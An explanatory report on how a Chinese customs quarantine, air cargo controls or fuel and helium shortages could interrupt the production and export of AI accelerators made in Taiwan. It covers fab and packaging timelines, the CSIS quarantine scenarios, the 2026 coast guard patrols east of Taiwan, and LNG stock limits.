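# How Political Pressure Short of War Could Interrupt the Supply of AI Chips

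## How are AI chips made, and why does so much depend on Taiwan?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. The computing power available to an AI developer, usually called compute, depends mostly on how many accelerators it can get and keep running.

No company makes an accelerator from start to finish. Typically an American firm designs the chip, a factory in Taiwan prints its circuits, the memory comes from South Korea, a second Taiwanese factory joins the processor and memory, and a contract manufacturer builds the finished part into a server. Nvidia, the largest designer, owns no chip factories. It relies on foundries, which are companies that make chips to other firms' designs, and in its filing for the year to January 2026 it names TSMC of Taiwan and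 Samsung of South Korea as its foundries. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, hires Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly and testing, and describes its supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia".

Taiwan is the hardest part of this supply chain to replace, and China claims the island as its territory. Governments have several ways to interrupt the chain without fighting. How soon AI developers would run short depends on which step governments interrupt and how long the later steps take.

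### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B300 is a useful example of how AI chips are made because it accounted for 63% of the company's accelerator sales by unit at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that reconstructs chip production from company accounts. Its successor, Rubin, which Nvidia expected to start shipping between August 2026 and January 2027, follows much the same route through the factories.

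Chip design takes years and happens largely in the United States. The finished design is a set of files, so it doesn't have to be shipped. Nvidia's lead over other designers is clearest in what it buys. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia's chips took 58.5% of TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging (the joining of processor and memory) and 69.3% of the world's spending on the memory that accelerators use. Google, Amazon and AMD account for most of the rest. Equipment suppliers expect this pattern to last. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Nvidia has reserved more than half of TSMC's packaging lines for 2026 and 2027.

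Production begins with wafer fabrication. A foundry takes a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, called a wafer, and builds circuits on it by depositing thin layers, patterning them with light and etching away the unwanted material. Meishi Journal's *3奈米晶圓廠建廠時程大解密*, an article on how long factories take to build, puts the process at 1,500 to 2,000 separate steps for a 3-nanometre (3 nm) chip, and three to four months from bare silicon to finished wafer. ("3 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation; smaller numbers are newer.) This is a minor source, but its timing fits what TSMC has told investors. Before 3 nm production began, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, explained that a start in the second half of 2022 would bring revenue only in early 2023, "because it takes a long tech cycle time" (quoted by SemiAnalysis). The B300 uses a process from the slightly older 5 nm family, so its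 wafers probably take somewhat less time.

All the leading American designers rely on TSMC for this step. Epoch AI lists TSMC's 4 nm-class processes for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips (the B300 is a Blackwell chip), 5 nm for Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's sixth-generation TPU, and 3 nm for AMD's MI350 and the seventh-generation TPU. The factories are also close together. TechNode (2026) reports that the Fab 18 complex in the Southern Taiwan Science Park is TSMC's primary 3 nm base, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* places the first 2 nm lines in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, also in Taiwan.

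High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is made separately from the processor. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor, so that data travels only a very short distance. One B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, compared with 80 on the H100 of a few years earlier. SK Hynix held 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64% a year before, with Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, therefore supply about five-sixths of it. Some diagrams show the stacking as part of TSMC's work, but mkwsemiconductors's *Five Fun HBM Facts* points out that the memory maker or its contractor stacks and tests the chips before sending them on. The research firm TrendForce, in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*,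 put production time at more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC first tests the finished wafers and cuts them into individual processors, or dies, which takes one to four weeks. It then mounts dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring and fixes the assembly to a base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, and virtually every high-end accelerator uses it. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. A failure at this point is expensive because the packager has to throw away the attached processor and memory too.

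TSMC has roughly 70% of the world's capacity for this kind of packaging. That share is based on investors' estimates for 2026, reported in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month at TSMC and another 50,000 to 60,000 at outside firms. TSMC does not publish its capacity, and the benchmarks that Epoch AI uses are lower, at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. Some of the outside firms' capacity is also in Taiwan. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* names the Taiwanese firm SPIL and the American firm Amkor among the packagers that have gained from TSMC's overflow, with Intel offering an alternative technique in the United States.

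Packaging and memory constrained AI chip production in 2025 more than wafers did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market that year, but only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers. Apple alone probably bought more 3 nm wafers than the four combined. In a shortage, TSMC could in principle have shifted wafers from phone chips to AI chips, but other customers used little packaging capacity that it could have reassigned. Wafer supply has since tightened. TechNode reported that by mid-2026 TSMC was making 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month and still could not fill its orders.

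Finally, contract manufacturers mount the accelerators on circuit boards and build them into servers, increasingly as whole racks, which are cabinets that hold dozens of chips and have their own liquid cooling. Hon Hai (Foxconn) had roughly 40% of the AI server market in spring 2026, the broadcaster TVBS reported. Its main rivals, including Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec, are also Taiwanese, but this step has spread further beyond Taiwan than any other. Taipei Times (2026) lists plants in Taiwan, China, the United States, Southeast Asia and Mexico. Assembly, testing and transit times vary by customer and are poorly documented, but a reasonable working assumption is a few weeks for assembly and testing and a few days in transit.

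### How many months of chips are in progress

| Step | Where it mostly happens | Largest firm's share | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Nvidia, 58.5% of TSMC's advanced packaging (2025) | Years, before production starts |
| Wafer fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC, about 90% of capacity at 5 nm and below (2025) | 3–4 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix, 50% (Q2 2026) | Over 6 months, alongside the wafers |
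| Testing, cutting and packaging | Taiwan | TSMC, about 70% of capacity (2026) | 9–12 weeks |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, China, Southeast Asia, Mexico, United States | Foxconn, about 40% (spring 2026) | Weeks |
| Delivery | Worldwide | No dominant carrier | Days |

Together, the Taiwanese steps take five to seven months to turn bare silicon into a finished accelerator. Production takes at least eight months when memory is included, because a stack of HBM takes more than six months to make and must be ready before the eight weeks of packaging begin. At any moment, therefore, about half a year's output of accelerators is still in production.

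The number of wafers in production at once is roughly the monthly rate multiplied by the number of months each step takes. TSMC was on course to start 180,000 3 nm wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). If each wafer takes three to four months, TSMC would have 540,000 to 720,000 of them in its factories at once, including wafers for phones and computers as well as accelerators. The same calculation for packaging and final testing, using the investors' capacity estimates and a duration of eight weeks, gives 220,000 to 260,000 packaging wafers.

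How soon an interruption affects deliveries depends on which stage of this pipeline it hits. If TSMC stopped starting new wafers today but finished those in hand, deliveries of accelerators would not fall for five to seven months. A stoppage at the start of the packaging line would reduce deliveries after about two months. Grounding cargo flights would delay deliveries within days. The long delay for wafers assumes that the factories keep running, since AI developers cannot use half-made wafers.

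Company accounts cover only the later stages of chip production. In January 2026, Nvidia held inventory valued at cost at $21.4 billion, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished chips and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI estimates that around 70% of the unfinished chips had already entered packaging. Nvidia counts a processor only once TSMC has handed it over, so these figures exclude the months' worth of wafers still in production at Fab 18.

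Lead time, the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods, is longer than production time. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) warns of lead times "of more than 12 months", and Nvidia repeated the warning in its accounts for the quarter to April 2026. Making the chip takes perhaps half of that. Much of the rest is spent waiting for factory capacity, and when capacity is this scarce, a factory cannot easily make up lost weeks.

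### Which chips are the "90%"?

Much writing on the subject relies on a figure that is close to right but rarely defined. Kumar (2026) writes in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* that TSMC makes "more than 90% of the world's advanced chips", but doesn't give a year or explain which chips count as advanced. Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study, that the highest-end chips were made almost entirely in Taiwan.

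Analysts usually say that TSMC had about 90% of the world's capacity for making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 5 nm and below in 2025, but this figure is more a convention than a measurement. Epoch AI notes that it may also include the older 7 nm generation, and uses a range of 85% to 95% in its own model. Competition in the most advanced chips has also increased. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on sale in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

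Shares of revenue are better documented, but they measure something different because they include older and cheaper chips. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took 75% of the revenue of pure-play foundries, firms whose business is making chips for others, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports TrendForce's figure of 72.5% for the previous quarter. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects only 44% for the year, because IDC's definition of the industry also includes companies that manufacture chips of their own design.

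For AI chips, the 90% figure is, if anything, too low. The main accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all contain processors made by TSMC, so its share for those four companies is close to 100%. The important exceptions are Chinese accelerators made in China. However, the 90% is TSMC's share, and TSMC doesn't make all its chips in Taiwan. It already operates a factory in Arizona and plans to begin 3 nm production there in the second half of 2027, TrendForce reports. For now, its newest processes and most of its output remain in Taiwan.

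### Chips leave by air, fuel arrives by sea

A finished 3 nm wafer sells for about $20,000, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and weighs around 130 grams, which works out to roughly $150,000 a kilogram before memory and packaging are added. Air freight costs a few dollars a kilogram, so hardly anyone would send such goods by sea, which takes weeks. Memory stacks fly from South Korea to Taiwan, and packaged accelerators fly from there to server plants. Complete racks are harder to transport because one can weigh well over a tonne. Those built in Mexico can cross into the United States by truck, and some data centre equipment, such as cooling and power gear, goes by sea.

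The fuel and materials that keep the factories running are heavy and cheap by comparison. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and the natural gas for its power stations comes in tankers that carry roughly 70,000 tonnes each. A large cargo aircraft lifts a little over 100 tonnes, so replacing one tanker would take more than 500 flights, and aircraft cannot safely carry liquefied gas in bulk anyway. Many industrial chemicals and construction materials also come by sea, although small, valuable items such as machine parts can come by air.

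If an operation stopped only ships, finished accelerators could still leave Taiwan by air. AI developers would lose supply later, once the factories ran short of fuel and chemicals and production fell. Restrictions on flights would stop deliveries at once, and completed chips would pile up in Taiwan. A jump in the cost of insuring ships bound for Taiwan is therefore evidence of risk to the factories' supplies, and only indirectly of risk to chip exports.

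### Three routes of interruption

Pressure "short of war" uses law, trade, licences or policing, without an armed attack or a declared or military blockade. It can include a quarantine, which is an operation led by coast guards or other law enforcement to control traffic to and from a place, for instance by ordering ships to submit to inspection. A blockade is a military operation to cut off most of that traffic.

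Within those limits, a government can interrupt the supply of accelerators in three ways. It can block transport, either by preventing ships or aircraft from making the journey or by making it so risky that their owners decide not to try. It can cut off inputs, either by delaying the ships that carry them or by refusing to sell a material, gas or machine part that the factories cannot get elsewhere in time. Or it can refuse an export licence, which a company needs before it ships a controlled product to a given buyer or country. These methods can overlap. For example, a quarantine that delays ships will cause a fuel shortage if it lasts.

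If a government refuses an export licence, the factories can keep running and aircraft can still carry the chips, but the intended buyer does not get them. The maker has to hold them or find another customer. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. They were probably intended for Chinese customers once the company had permission to export them.

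## How could China restrict Taiwan's trade without going to war?

China's simplest option is to require ships bound for Taiwan to clear their cargo with Chinese customs officials first, and to send its coast guard after those that refuse. This would be a quarantine, and Beijing would have good reason to avoid calling it a blockade, because a blockade is an act of war and could give the United States and others legal grounds to help Taiwan. Since China regards Taiwan as a province and not a separate state, it can describe the inspections as domestic law enforcement in its own waters and deny that they are an act of war.

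During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy called his naval operation around Cuba a "quarantine" because "blockade" would have implied a state of war. *Implications of a Coercive Quarantine of Taiwan* (Martin, Gunness and colleagues, 2022) suggests that Beijing could follow this model. Kennedy used the American navy to enforce his quarantine, but China would probably put coast guard ships in front and keep its warships further back.

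China already has laws it could use to restrict Taiwan's trade. The Lowy Institute's *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot* lists a coast guard law, a revised maritime traffic law and a 2024 coast guard order that let Chinese officers board, inspect and detain foreign vessels in waters China claims. The coast guard law, passed in 2021, also permits "all necessary measures, including the use of weapons", according to gCaptain's *China Expands Patrols of Taiwan’s Pacific Coast, Raising Maritime Tensions*.

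International law gives a coastal state only limited power over foreign merchant ships. The state controls fishing and seabed resources in its exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles from shore, but those ships remain free to sail through. Its customs powers stop at 24 nautical miles. Even a government with an undisputed claim to Taiwan would have no general right to stop a container ship 100 miles out and check its cargo.

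### A customs rule, step by step

*How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two versions of a quarantine. It draws on tabletop exercises, private consultations and a survey of experts. China has published no doctrine for such an operation, so the report's ship numbers and durations are informed guesses about what China could do.

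In the limited version, China readies its coast guard, maritime safety agency and navy days or weeks in advance. It also calls up its maritime militia, trained and armed crews aboard fishing boats. It then announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" that require every cargo ship and tanker entering Taiwan to file an advance declaration with Chinese customs. Officers may board and search ships that have not filed and question their crews, and the owners face fines and restrictions on doing business in China.

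The rules take effect 48 hours after the announcement. The delay gives Chinese ships time to get into position and captains already at sea time to file, which makes the rules look more like ordinary regulation. China doesn't name an inspection area but concentrates on Kaohsiung, the southern port that handled about 57% of Taiwan's maritime trade in 2022. Over the next week, Chinese officers stop and search only one or two ships, both Taiwanese-owned. If most companies have filed by then, China starts to withdraw, although more of its ships stay around the island than before.

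The full version uses the same rule and the same notice period, but covers the whole island and involves far more force.

| | Limited quarantine | Full quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Unannounced; mainly Kaohsiung | Whole island, out to 24 nautical miles |
| Coast guard and maritime safety ships | More than 10 off Kaohsiung, fewer off Taichung and Taipei | More than 36 |
| Militia boats | About 20 | About 40 |
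| Navy | Nearly 30 warships at a distance | Similar, plus an aircraft carrier group |
| Ships stopped | One or two in total | At least one or two a day; several seized |
| Duration | About a week | Over two weeks |

Trade suffers noticeably only in the full version. Ships with approved paperwork can still enter, but many companies delay sailings because they don't know how China will treat them. The searches themselves cause little of the disruption. One or two searches a day for two weeks comes to 14 to 28 ships, a small number for an island with several busy international ports.

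Taiwan would struggle to respond in kind, because it has 10 oceangoing coast guard ships to China's 150 or more. If it sent its navy to escort merchant ships, Beijing could accuse it of militarising a customs dispute, as the Lowy Institute article points out. Outside help is also uncertain. In the CSIS survey, only 13% of American experts and 9% of Taiwanese experts were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine. These figures leave out experts who thought intervention merely likely. A more informative finding is that the experts doubted intervention more in a quarantine than in a blockade or an invasion.

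### Why most shipping companies might comply

Filing a declaration takes a shipping company little work. Refusing could lead to a fine, a detained ship and crew, and the loss of business in China, the world's largest trading nation. Container lines often call at Kaohsiung on routes that also include Chinese ports, and few would give up those ports to dispute China's jurisdiction. CSIS therefore thinks that threats alone could make most companies comply.

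Beijing wouldn't need every shipping company to comply. CSIS would count compliance by around 75% of companies as a considerable success, though it doesn't derive that figure from shipping data. Some compliance would be automatic, because Chinese-flagged ships carry a significant share of the traffic and would all obey. Several companies based in Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere would probably refuse publicly. Taiwan could also penalise companies that comply, which would make the choice harder for those with large businesses on the island.

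The best precedent is the air defence identification zone that China declared over much of the East China Sea in 2013. China demanded that aircraft crossing it identify themselves, and many airlines complied, including American ones, even though the US government rejected the zone.

A ship that files its declaration can unload as usual. If every company complied, China would have shown that it controls access to Taiwan, but chip factories would still have their fuel and chemicals. The supply of chips is at risk when ships stay away. They might do so because China refuses clearance, because owners fear a seizure, or because insurers raise the price of the voyage. Charter contracts can also keep ships away, since they commonly allow a captain to avoid an unsafe port.

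### The patrols east of Taiwan since June 2026

China has now begun part of this on a much smaller scale. In May 2026, Japan and the Philippines said they would open formal talks on their maritime boundary. Beijing objected that the talks involved waters off Taiwan, and on 1 June it sent two coast guard cutters, the 5,000-ton Daishan and the 3,000-ton Baita, to the island's Pacific side. Earlier visits there had been short and infrequent. The Institute for the Study of War's *The PRC Normalizes “Law Enforcement” East of Taiwan* (2026) describes this as the first continuous Chinese coast guard presence in the area, reaching about 200 nautical miles out.

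On 6 June, Chinese state media announced an additional "special maritime traffic law-enforcement operation". The next day a maritime safety ship, the Hai Xun 06, radioed three passing merchant ships, flagged in Singapore, Liberia and Benin, to ask for their ports of departure and destination and how many people were aboard. Bloomberg, cited by Taipei Times, reported that this was the first publicly known case of Chinese government ships questioning foreign merchant vessels in those waters. Taiwan's coast guard told the ships to ignore the questions. It said that Chinese vessels had not boarded, inspected, approached or interfered with any ship (Blanchard, 2026, *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships*).

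Chinese state media gave a different account. When the special operation ended on 10 June, they said it had "inspected 198 passing vessels and rectified violations involving three ships", according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Says Sovereignty Cannot be Violated* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if "inspected" includes identifying a ship by radio or from its tracking signal. Nearly 200 physical searches in four days would have been hard to hide, and would be far more than even the full quarantine scenario involves.

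The coast guard patrols continued after the special operation ended. On 1 July, Taiwan told Taiwanese ships off the east coast to ignore any Chinese demand to board or inspect them, and promised to intervene if necessary, according to *China Launches Coast Guard Patrol East Of Taiwan Despite International Pushback* (Jackson and Blanchard, 2026). Three days later, a group led by the cutter Xiushan relieved the first pair. *Beijing sends new coastguard force into waters east of Taiwan* (Shi, 2026) reports that a coast guard spokesman, Jiang Lue, now listed "inspection operations" among the patrols' tasks, along with fisheries protection and rescue.

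A record 244 Chinese government ships appeared around Taiwan in July 2026, compared with 55 in June and 58 in July 2025, according to Taipei Times' *Coast guard deploys patrols to ‘monitor’ China ships in east* (2026). Another 152 appeared in the first three weeks of August. About 60% were coast guard ships, and the rest were research and other government vessels. These totals exclude warships and cover all the waters around Taiwan, so they are only weak evidence of how many ships were questioning merchant traffic in the east.

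In mid-August, an aerial patrol photographed a boat off Taiwan's east coast that a Taiwanese aviation company identified as a Chinese militia vessel. The Straits Times' *China militia boat spotted for first time off Taiwan's east coast* (2026) calls it the first known sighting of such a boat there. China also surveyed the seabed east of Taiwan from 10 to 31 August. Its coast guard announced further patrols on 31 July, 3 September and 31 October. In its coverage of the October patrol, Chinese television showed a ship announcing by radio that it was enforcing the law and offering help. gCaptain's *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026) notes that the footage showed a fishing trawler but didn't make clear whom the crew was addressing.

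The latest Chinese coast guard patrol came on 30 November, two days after Taiwan's local elections. Taiwan detected two ships, one 53 nautical miles east of Orchid Island and the other 186 nautical miles east of Green Island. By then China had publicised at least seven patrols, according to gCaptain's *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol* (2026). As of early December, there were no reports that China had boarded, seized or delayed a merchant ship east of Taiwan. The nearest precedent is from February 2024, when Chinese officers boarded a Taiwanese tourist boat near the Kinmen islands, just off the Chinese coast, to check its papers.

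Beijing says the patrols are lawful, keep navigation orderly and protect fishermen from both sides of the Taiwan Strait. The state news agency Xinhua repeats that the waters are under Chinese jurisdiction in *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island* (2026). Taiwan says it alone has rights over its exclusive economic zone there. Raymond Sung, deputy head of the council that runs Taiwan's coast guard, said in November that China "cannot acquire jurisdiction that did not previously exist" by repeating its claims. In July, Taiwan had also complained to Beijing through third countries and private channels, according to Focus Taiwan's *Concerns over Chinese sea operations raised with Beijing, Taiwan says* (2026).

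China could be practising for a blockade, as Taiwanese officials believe, but the evidence so far fits equally well with the more limited aim of building a record of having policed these waters. The recent patrols have involved two ships at a time and have mostly stayed far outside the 24-mile zone. The CSIS scenarios involve more than ten ships off Kaohsiung alone, on the opposite side of the island. China has announced no customs rule, deadline or penalty. The patrols' radio questions most closely resemble a quarantine, because a customs declaration would require much the same information. To impose a quarantine, China would need a new announcement and a large redeployment, although its crews would by then have months of experience in the area.

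### Could inspections reach chips that leave by air?

Both CSIS scenarios concern goods entering Taiwan by ship, so neither would directly delay finished accelerators, which leave by plane. To stop these chips, China would have to extend its rules to aircraft and exports.

Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet from 2015 to 2018, suggested in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that Beijing could justify a quarantine of Taiwan by alleging violations of Chinese law, including laws on making or exporting chips.

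Paperwork would again take China the least effort. China could require airlines to send it a cargo list before each departure from Taiwan, and ban those that refused from Chinese airports. It could then deny clearance to certain goods, such as AI accelerators, or to certain buyers. An airline with many flights to the mainland would find it hard to refuse. The response to the 2013 air zone is only weak evidence that airlines would comply, because China asked them then just to report their flights, which took almost no effort. Refusing to carry a customer's chips, or revealing what is in the shipment, is a much larger concession.

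Physical inspection would be harder still. Officers can board a ship at sea, but an aircraft has to land before they can inspect it. Martin and colleagues describe how the Chinese air force could patrol around Taiwan, intercept approaching aircraft and divert some to mainland airports for screening. Officials would then release them, turn them back or hold them for further inspection. This describes flights into Taiwan. To catch exports, China would have to do the same to outbound flights, day and night, with enough staff on the ground to unload and search them. Checking only cargo planes would miss the freight that passenger planes carry.

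International aviation law forbids governments from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. If a crew ignored the order and kept flying towards Japan, the Chinese fighter pilots would have to let the plane go or threaten to shoot it down. The coast guard could not intercept planes, so the operation would be military from the beginning and much harder to present as customs enforcement.

Chinese controls on flights to Taiwan would probably depend on airlines' cooperation even more than a sea quarantine would depend on shipping companies'. They would also work faster, since airlines can cancel flights within hours.

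### What 26 wargames found about escalation

A quarantine that begins short of war could escalate into one. CSIS examined this risk in a separate project, published in July 2025, by running 26 wargames set in 2028. The teams used "blockade" to mean anything from coast guard boardings to a regional war.

The designers arranged the games along two scales. One was how much force China used. At the bottom, its coast guard and militia boarded ships bound for Taiwan. At the top, its forces attacked American and Japanese targets as well. The other scale was the response, from a cautious Taiwan acting alone to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. In 19 games, the designers fixed both levels in advance to see what would happen if neither side could change course. In five "free-play" games, the teams chose their own levels. (The launch briefing doesn't explain the remaining two.)

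Each game ran for 20 turns, each representing one week. The designers calculated how many merchant ships would be willing to sail, how many would get through, and how their cargo would affect Taiwan's economy, particularly its electricity supply. The players saw these results before deciding what to do the following week.

Only the war games that opened with coast guard boardings began below the threshold of war. The briefing lists these as the mildest scenarios but doesn't say how many there were. Its main worked example began with much more violence, with China attacking ships offshore and the United States and Taiwan escorting convoys, so its results don't forecast the effects of a customs quarantine. In that game, Taiwan's electricity output fell to 35% of its peacetime level before recovering. The United States and Taiwan together lost more than 100 merchant ships, both sides lost hundreds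 of aircraft, and thousands of people were killed or wounded.

The 26 blockade wargames in Cancian and Heginbotham's *Lights Out?* are relevant to a quarantine because they show how a crisis might escalate. The researchers found pressure to escalate at every level, sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. Some free-play games became highly violent, while in others the teams found a way to stop. *Lights Out?* concludes that a blockade would be neither low-cost nor low-risk for Beijing and could lead to a large-scale war. The games can't show how often a crisis would get out of hand, because there were only 26 and most had the level of violence fixed beforehand.

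Researchers disagree about how likely a quarantine is to lead to fighting. CSIS argues that a quarantine run by the coast guard carries less risk of a military clash than a blockade and is easy to call off, since Beijing can declare success at any time. Martin and colleagues expect a quarantine to escalate rapidly to the use of force, because shortages would push the United States to act quickly.

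Much of the disagreement arises because the two analyses consider different scenarios. CSIS's limited quarantine lasts a week and lets most ships through, so there would be few shortages to react to. Martin and colleagues consider a longer confrontation in which China controls access by sea and air. The more a quarantine reduced Taiwan's supplies, and so threatened chip production, the less likely it would be to remain a police operation.

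At the CSIS launch, Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, said other countries might not join an American response if their ships only had to take a somewhat longer route. That would make a mild quarantine easier for China to sustain. Swift called for separate wargames on quarantines, which he considered less dangerous than blockades but even less studied.

### Why Beijing might hold back

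The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has also wargamed China's options. ASPI judges in *The Taiwan scenarios 1* that China's leader, Xi Jinping, would prefer to wear Taiwan down gradually. If he wanted faster results, he would probably choose a quarantine or covert subversion over open force, because a failed war could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. That risk gives Beijing a reason to prefer a quarantine to a blockade or an invasion.

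A customs rule that still let most ships reach port would also cost far less than a war or a blockade. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about 10% of its output in the first year, and a blockade about 5%. It estimated that China would lose roughly 17% of its output in a war and 9% in a blockade. These figures are for much more severe disruptions, so they shouldn't be used to estimate the cost of a customs rule. China could also inspect ships near Taiwanese ports without closing the Taiwan Strait to its own trade.

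A quarantine could still hurt China. Other governments could impose sanctions, and foreign companies might move business out of China as well as Taiwan. If most shipping companies ignored the quarantine, Beijing would be embarrassed, because it would be unable to enforce its own rule without more violence than it wanted to use.

China also needs Taiwanese chips. In 2019, the mainland took roughly 30% of Taiwan's exports, mostly semiconductors, according to Martin and colleagues. Chinese factories put many of them into phones, computers and other electronics, so losing them would hurt a large export industry. Under a selective quarantine, however, Beijing could let shipments to the mainland pass while delaying others. That would reduce the risk to China, but Taiwan might still retaliate by withholding the chips, or its chip factories might lose power and stop supplying anyone.

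### Does a "silicon shield" protect Taiwan?

The belief that chips protect Taiwan is known as the "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularized with a 2001 book of that title. The first argument for it is that China will not attack factories it depends on. The second is that the United States and its allies also depend on those factories, and so have a strong reason to defend the island. AI has strengthened the second argument since 2001, because almost every leading American accelerator now contains a processor made by TSMC.

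Sceptics such as Martin and colleagues argue that Taiwan's dominance in chips makes it more vulnerable, because it gives China an economic motive to take control of the island as well as a political one. Captured factories would be hard to keep running, because they need foreign machines, parts and engineers. With a quarantine, China would not need to run the factories, because it could gain from the fear that they might stop.

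The shield's effect is also hard to test, because military risk, American policy and the state of China's own forces could each explain why China has not attacked Taiwan, even if chips played no part. At the CSIS event, Swift complained that strategists tend to credit their own policies when a war does not happen and seldom investigate the actual reason.

The two arguments are strongest for an invasion or a bombing campaign, which could destroy the factories and would probably bring in other countries. They are weaker for a quarantine imposed through a customs rule, which leaves the factories standing, can exempt China's own purchases, and gives foreign governments less cause to fight. The world's dependence on Taiwan's chips may even work against Taiwan, if governments that fear a shortage press Taipei to accept Chinese inspections so that deliveries can continue.

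Supporters of the silicon shield worry that if factories are built elsewhere, foreign governments will care less about Taiwan once they can buy advanced chips from Arizona. Martin and colleagues recommend spreading production anyway. They argue that countries with other sources of chips would be under less pressure to demand a quick end to a quarantine, which would leave more time to settle it without force. But Taiwan might then have to endure the quarantine for longer.

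## What happens to chip factories when fuel and gases are cut off?

A chip factory that loses electricity ruins some of the wafers it is working on and can take weeks to return to normal. A shortage of helium, which carries heat away from wafers, does damage more slowly, because factories can recycle the gas, draw on stocks or buy from another country. Taiwan imports its helium and nearly all the fuel for its power stations, so a quarantine that kept ships away would eventually threaten both supplies.

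During the Gulf war of 2026, the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz from March cut off most exports from Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium and roughly 30% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG). TSMC's sales nevertheless kept rising. This is good evidence that Taiwan's chipmaking can withstand the loss of one distant supplier, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand a quarantine, which would obstruct every supplier's ships.

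### Why a factory cannot pause

Chip factories run day and night, and many production steps take place in a vacuum or at a tightly controlled temperature. When the power fails, pumps stop, furnaces cool and the wafers inside the machines are often ruined. Wafers waiting in sealed boxes can survive a short outage, but some need their next step within hours, before their exposed surfaces oxidise. Batteries and generators keep safety systems and some sensitive equipment running, but rarely a whole production line. Once the power is back, engineers have to clean and test each machine before processing new wafers.

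In June 2019, a 13-minute power failure hit the memory factories that Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) and Western Digital share in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plants took about a month to return to normal, and Western Digital alone lost about 6 exabytes of flash memory. A half-hour failure at Samsung's Pyeongtaek plant in 2018 cost the company around 50 billion won, or $46 million. Most of the damage happens when the machines stop, so it makes little difference whether the power returns in ten minutes or an hour.

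TSMC has 540,000 to 720,000 wafers of 3 nm chips in production at any time, which would sell for roughly $11 billion to $14 billion when finished. An island-wide blackout would put all of them at risk at once, though some would survive.

Chip factories need helium to cool wafers evenly during etching, when a thin layer of the gas carries heat from each wafer to the cooled plate beneath it. They also use helium to find leaks in vacuum equipment, flush out other gases and carry chemicals to the wafer. According to Kara's *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (2026), helium also cools the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Neon could replace helium in some of these uses, but the physicist Moses Chan estimates in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that it might cost 10,000 times as much. A factory with warning of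 a helium shortage could at least finish the wafers in its machines and slow down in an orderly way.

### Taiwan stores less than two weeks of gas

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to Lin, Hart and colleagues in *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, and reportedly holds less than two months of coal and natural gas for its power stations. The gas stock is smaller than this combined figure suggests, because liquefied natural gas (LNG) must be kept in insulated tanks at about −162°C, while coal can be stored in heaps for months. Taiwanese law requires gas suppliers to hold at least 11 days' supply, rising to 14 days in 2027.

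Gas generated about 42% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, and the share has probably grown since, because the island's last working nuclear reactor closed in May 2025. TSMC used around 8% of the island's electricity in 2023, by S&P Global's estimate, and could use 24% by 2030.

Taiwan burns more than 20 million tonnes of LNG a year, which takes about 300 tankers, or nearly one a day. If consumption stayed the same and stocks began at 11 days, they would run out in:

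| Share of LNG deliveries lost | Time until tanks are empty |
|---|---|
| One third | 33 days |
| Half | 22 days |
| All | 11 days |

The power company could extend these times by burning more coal and rationing electricity, but it would have to act before the tanks were empty. Lin and colleagues judge that losing even half of Taiwan's imports would cause serious harm, and that stopping most fuel would make electricity distribution fail progressively.

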